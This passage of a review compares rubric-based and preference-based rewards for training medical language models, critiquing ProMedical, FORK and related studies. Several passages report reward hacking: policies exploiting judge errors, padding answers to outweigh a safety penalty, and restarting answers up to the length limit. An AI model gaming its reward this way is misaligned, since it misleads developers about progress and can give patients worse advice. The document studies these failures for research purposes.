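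GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy can learn to exploit this judge's errors, which would look like improvement on a test graded by the same judge. When Gunjal and colleagues varied the judge used in training, policies scored 25.0% to 27.9% with rubrics and 22.0% to 25.4% without. Rubrics raised scores with every judge, by as much as 4.7 points with Qwen-7B-Instruct. The benefit of showing the criteria therefore doesn't depend on one training judge, though it could still depend on the grader.

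### ProMedical

Geng and colleagues combine the two formats. Their labels are pairwise, but each label covers only one criterion.

Three language models answered about 52,000 medical questions selected from public datasets. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a rubric for each question. Medical professionals corrected the rubrics in batches of 500, and the corrected versions served as examples for the next batch. By the end, the professionals accepted 96.4% of the rubrics. GPT-4.1 then judged the answers against each criterion and agreed with the experts 93.2% of the time.

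The 8-billion-parameter reward model takes a criterion as input along with the prompt and the answer. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to one criterion at a time, so the same answer can receive a different reward under each criterion.

If a pair of answers about the feverish baby has twelve criteria, it can therefore become twelve training examples. One example gives the reward model the criterion about urgent care and trains it to rate answer B higher, while another gives it the criterion about comfort and trains it to rate answer A higher. Nobody has to weigh comfort against urgent care, so the reward model doesn't have to infer that weighting.

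Geng and colleagues rank two answers overall by first counting safety violations, and the answer with fewer ranks higher. If the counts are equal, they compare the weighted share of the main criteria that each answer meets. If those shares are also equal, they compare bonus points for qualities such as empathy.

#### The headline gains belong to the judge

Geng and colleagues tested the reward model on 795 new cases that licensed physicians had labelled. Each case took about half an hour, which makes roughly 400 hours for a single reading of the test set. The figures are percentages of correct choices between two answers:

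| Judge | Overall ranking | Safety criteria only |
|---|---|---|
| PairRM-LLaMA3-8B, a general reward model | 58.95 | 60.43 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 64.30 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5 | 76.42 | 77.39 |
| ProMedical's reward model | 86.55 | 87.39 |

In their abstract, Geng and colleagues report improvements of 22.3% in overall accuracy and 21.7% in safety compliance, and credit them to the policy they trained with this reward model. But the numbers match the reward model's own results in this table, where it beats the untrained Qwen3-8B by 22.25 percentage points on the overall ranking and 21.75 on safety. Both models were choosing between answers that other models had written, so the gains are evidence of a better judge but don't show that any policy learned to give safer advice.

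The reward model performed well on this test, detecting 86.8% of safety violations compared with 73.9% for GPT-5, though it had the advantage of having learned from rubrics and labels produced by the same process as the test. About one violation in eight would still go unpenalized during training, so the model is not a dependable veto on unsafe responses.

#### Relabelling the same pairs

A smaller experiment separates the two questions that most studies mix together, whether a model sees the criteria and whether it learns from each one separately. Geng and colleagues took an existing set of medical preferences, UltraMedical-Preference, and relabelled the pairs with rubrics from several methods. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the new labels in three formats. The scores are for the UltraMedical preference benchmark:

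| Training format | Rubrics made with the method of Gunjal and colleagues | ProMedical's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| One overall label, criteria hidden | 79.03 | 81.94 |
| One overall label, criteria shown | 80.10 | 82.32 |
| One label per criterion | 81.32 | 83.60 |

Showing the criteria improved scores, and using separate labels improved them further. Geng and colleagues found the same order with all four sets of rubrics they tried, and again when they replaced Qwen with a Llama model. Each step added between 0.2 and 1.6 points.

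These improvements are small, and the last one could also come from extra training, since one label per criterion turns each pair into many training examples. The rubrics mattered about as much as the format. The score was 80.53 with the original labels. Relabelling with ProMedical's rubrics raised it to 81.94 even with the criteria hidden, while relabelling with the other rubrics in the table lowered it to 79.03. The figure for the original labels is identical for Qwen and Llama, which suggests that Geng and colleagues copied it from one source instead of measuring it twice.

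#### What happened to the policies

Geng and colleagues also trained policies with GRPO on different rewards. The policy trained with ProMedical's reward did better on both HealthBench and their own test than either a policy trained with a reward from UltraMedical-Preference or one trained with the method of Gunjal and colleagues.

Of the five studies, ProMedical comes closest to comparing finer criteria with ordinary preferences in medical training. But the preferences and the criteria came from different datasets, so the two rewards differ in their questions, answers and labelling as well as their format. ProMedical's own test also favours the criteria-based reward, because both give bonus points for the same kinds of qualities.

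A further comparison covers four ways of training on ProMedical's data:

| Training | Overall accuracy on ProMedical's test |
|---|---|
| DPO on overall preferences | 72.05 |
| GRPO, safety blended into one weighted sum | 73.15 |
| PPO, safety as a veto | 74.20 |
| GRPO, safety as a veto | 76.39 |

The DPO policy is not an independent test of pairwise preferences, because its preferences came from the rubric scores and so already reflect the criteria and the priority of safety. The algorithm also matters, since switching from PPO to GRPO with the same reward added 2.2 points, about half the size of DPO's deficit.

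The two GRPO rows use different combining rules, and the one with the veto scores 3.2 points higher. When Geng and colleagues replaced the veto with a softer penalty, the policy wrote very long answers that earned enough extra credit to outweigh the penalty.

Geng and colleagues also report that the veto raised the policy's safety score from 81.50 to 90.26, but the second figure is doubtful. The trained policy's scores on the main criteria, the bonus criteria and safety (90.85, 92.80 and 90.26) are identical to the reward model's scores in a different table, most likely because of a copying error. The comparison also has no row for the untrained policy, so it can't support the gains reported in the abstract.

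### FORK

Answers can meet more criteria while getting longer and less accurate. One direct remedy is to reward answers for leaving out unnecessary or incorrect content. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) do this in *Eat Your Precision* with a reward called FORK. They treat the usual weighted sum as a measure of recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer contains. They then add precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct.

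A language model first splits the answer into units of about one sentence. For each criterion that the answer meets, the judge lists the units that contribute to it, and those units share one point of credit equally. If one sentence advises urgent care for a baby under three months, it gets the whole point. If four sentences each name a danger sign, each gets a quarter. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for that answer. The judge separately checks whether each unit is correct. With $n$ units,

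$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i, \qquad \text{reward} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

where $N_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is necessary, $C_i$ is 1 if it is correct, and β sets the importance of recall relative to precision (once more a different β from the drift penalty's).

Suppose an answer about the fever meets three of four equally weighted criteria, and six of its ten sentences are necessary and correct. Its recall is 0.75 and its precision is 0.6, so with β at 1 the reward is 0.67. If the policy adds ten sentences of padding, precision falls to 0.3 and the reward to 0.43, whereas a weighted sum of the criteria would stay at 0.75.

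#### Results against an overall preference

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the medical part of RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues also used, and tested it on 1,391 new prompts. GPT-5.4 graded the results. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-5.4, without seeing the rubric, preferred the trained policy's answer to the base model's:

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Characters per answer |
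|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Weighted sum with two added criteria, for necessity and correctness | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, judge asked directly which units are necessary | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK's recall was 3.2 points lower than the weighted sum's, but its precision was more than twice as high. The two methods also gave opposite results on whether training had improved the answers. The abstract's comparison, from 10.6% to 68.0%, uses a different baseline, the OnlineRubrics method of Rezaei and colleagues, so it understates the gap between FORK and the weighted sum.

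The weighted sum was an unusually weak baseline, however. Its answers averaged 9,195 characters, about the most that the 2,000-token limit allows. In one example from Ryu and colleagues, the policy finishes its answer and starts it again, repeatedly, until it reaches the limit. Mahmoud and colleagues' policies wrote far shorter answers after training on the same prompts. The weighted sum failed to win 97% of its comparisons, and some of those results may reflect this restarting, which a developer could probably stop by simpler means.

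The comparison with the overall preference is closer and more useful, but it doesn't test ordinary pairwise training. A language model supplied the preferences, with no physicians involved. It read the rubric, then rated both answers for coverage, correctness and necessity before choosing one. In the two-by-two design, this is an overall verdict from a judge that sees the criteria. The criteria were available in both arms, so the difference between the arms doesn't measure what the criteria contribute.

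The win rate also resembles the preference arm's training reward. During training, the judge compared each answer with the base model's and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The test repeats this comparison with a different judge and without the rubric. FORK trained on recall and precision instead, so matching the preference arm on this measure counts in its favour, but its lead of 2.6 percentage points on 1,391 prompts could be due to chance. The lead on HealthBench was similar, at 74.1% to 71.6%. With different instructions for the judge, FORK led by 84.8% to 80.8% on RubricHub but trailed by 88.6% to 89.4% on HealthBench.

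FORK's clearest advantage is in recall, where it led by 5 points on RubricHub and by 2.4 on HealthBench. One possible reason is that once all 16 answers to a prompt beat the base model's answer, they all earn a preference reward of 1, so GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. Comparing two of the policy's own answers wouldn't have this limit, so the lower recall under the preference reward may come from comparing answers with the base model's and not from judging each answer as a whole.

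The training judge was also most reliable on overall preferences, although finer verdicts contain more information. Ryu and colleagues measured how well its decisions on 40 answers correlated with the majority decision of three leading models. The correlation was 0.85 for overall preferences, 0.72 for single criteria, 0.70 for correctness and 0.53 for necessity.

#### What the precision term does and doesn't fix

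The rule for combining criteria into a reward mattered more than the added criteria. When Ryu and colleagues added necessity and correctness to the rubric as two more items, the win rate barely changed. RubricHub's medical rubrics average about 26 criteria, so two more have little effect on a sum. FORK's formula instead keeps the reward low when precision is low, no matter how high recall is.

FORK's answers were longer than the base model's, and GPT-5.4 rated them safer but no more accurate. On a scale from 1 to 7, FORK scored 4.81 for factual correctness, the base model 4.90 and the weighted sum 3.77. For safety, they scored 6.06, 5.46 and 4.98 respectively. The ratings don't cover the preference arm, FORK's closest rival, so they can't show which of the two gives safer advice.

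FORK still lets an answer make up for a missing referral by meeting enough minor criteria, because recall is a weighted sum. Answer D, which met eight minor criteria but never advised urgent care, therefore still scores higher than answer C. If both have a precision of 0.6, D's reward is 0.63 and C's is 0.59. To prevent this, a team would have to add a veto or a penalty for missing essential criteria.

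Unlike a weighted sum, the precision term can also penalize correct advice that the rubric omits, because a unit counts as necessary only if it contributes to a listed criterion. Suppose the rubric for the fever prompt doesn't mention aspirin. Adding "Never give a baby aspirin" to the ten-sentence answer would lower its precision from 6/10 to 6/11 and its reward from 0.67 to 0.63, so training would discourage a warning that could prevent serious harm. Under a weighted sum, the warning wouldn't change the reward. Before using FORK in medicine, a team should have clinicians read the units that the judge marks as unnecessary, which made up 51% of the base model's units in one sample.

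### A simulated residency and a heart-question study

The strongest evidence from clinicians comes from a study that doesn't appear to include a preference arm. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in simulated consultations of up to 60 messages. Another language model plays the patient and may hold back an important fact. In one case, a woman with swollen lips mentions "a blood pressure pill" but names the drug, which is causing the swelling, only if asked.

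After each consultation, a judge given the true diagnosis scores 26 aspects of the policy's work separately. The main reward runs from 0 to 3, with a third of it based on the quality of the management plan and two-ninths on the diagnosis. A critical failure subtracts 1 to 3 points, so even the smallest deduction equals the most that the management plan can add.

Clinicians who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained model to the same model before this training in 87.6% of 97 cases (95% confidence interval about 80% to 93%). In simulated consultations with difficult patients, the trained model also missed 31% fewer warning signs of serious illness. These results show that simulation, detailed scoring and penalties together improved the model. They don't show how much the detailed scoring contributed, because no comparison model was trained on the same consultations with a single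 overall score or preference.

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, from June 2026, compares different rewards, but all of them use the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B and tested it on 500 heart-related prompts from HealthBench. The base model's accuracy was 36.2%. Accuracy rose to 39.6% with a weighted sum as the reward and to 41.2% with a criteria-informed overall score. The difference between the two rewards is well within the margin of error, which is about 4 points on each figure. Part of the improvement over the base model comes from supervised training before reinforcement learning.

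Two reshaped versions of the weighted sum did much better, at 49.8% and 50.2%. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* attributes the higher result partly to a bonus for prompts with many criteria, which is supposed to make difficult prompts count for more. The bonus can't do this under GRPO, because it multiplies the rewards of all six answers to a prompt by the same number, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels it.

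The other changes include a separate deduction for unwanted content and a slight curve that favours high scores. They seem modest for a 10-point improvement. The researchers appear to have trained each version only once, so another team should repeat the result before relying on it.

### Law and finance

Outside medicine, research on high-stakes professional advice appears to cover evaluation but not training. PRBench, which Scale AI released in 2025, tests models on legal and financial tasks with rubrics that professionals wrote. ProfBench, which NVIDIA released the same year, covers finance and consulting along with physics and chemistry. Either benchmark could supply held-out criteria for a training experiment, but neither compares a policy trained on preferences with one trained on finer criteria. No such comparison seems to exist for law or finance.

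The medical results may not carry over to other domains. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a weighted sum did far more damage in medicine than in science, and it improved writing. In law, as in medicine, omitting a single point, such as a filing deadline, can outweigh everything else in an answer, but a rubric for a contract question might be harder or easier to satisfy by merely mentioning things than a medical one.

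### Where each study fits

The table covers only rewards that researchers used to train a policy, so it leaves out ProMedical's relabelling experiment. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* would go in the same two rows as the heart-question study.

| Part of the design | Medical studies that include it |
|---|---|
| Judge doesn't see the criteria, one overall score | Gunjal and colleagues |
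| Judge doesn't see the criteria, separate scores under general headings | Gunjal and colleagues, with a fixed list for every prompt |
| Judge sees the criteria, one overall score or preference | Gunjal and colleagues; Ryu and colleagues (preference arm); the heart-question study |
| Judge sees the criteria, separate scores | Gunjal and colleagues; Geng and colleagues; Ryu and colleagues (weighted sum and FORK); Liévin and colleagues, with fixed criteria and the true diagnosis; the heart-question study |
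| Physicians' pairwise preferences on the same prompts, without a rubric | Empty; Geng and colleagues use an existing preference dataset instead |
| Control arm with irrelevant criteria | Empty |
| Equal expert hours for preferences and criteria | Empty |
| Physicians count serious errors in every arm | Empty |
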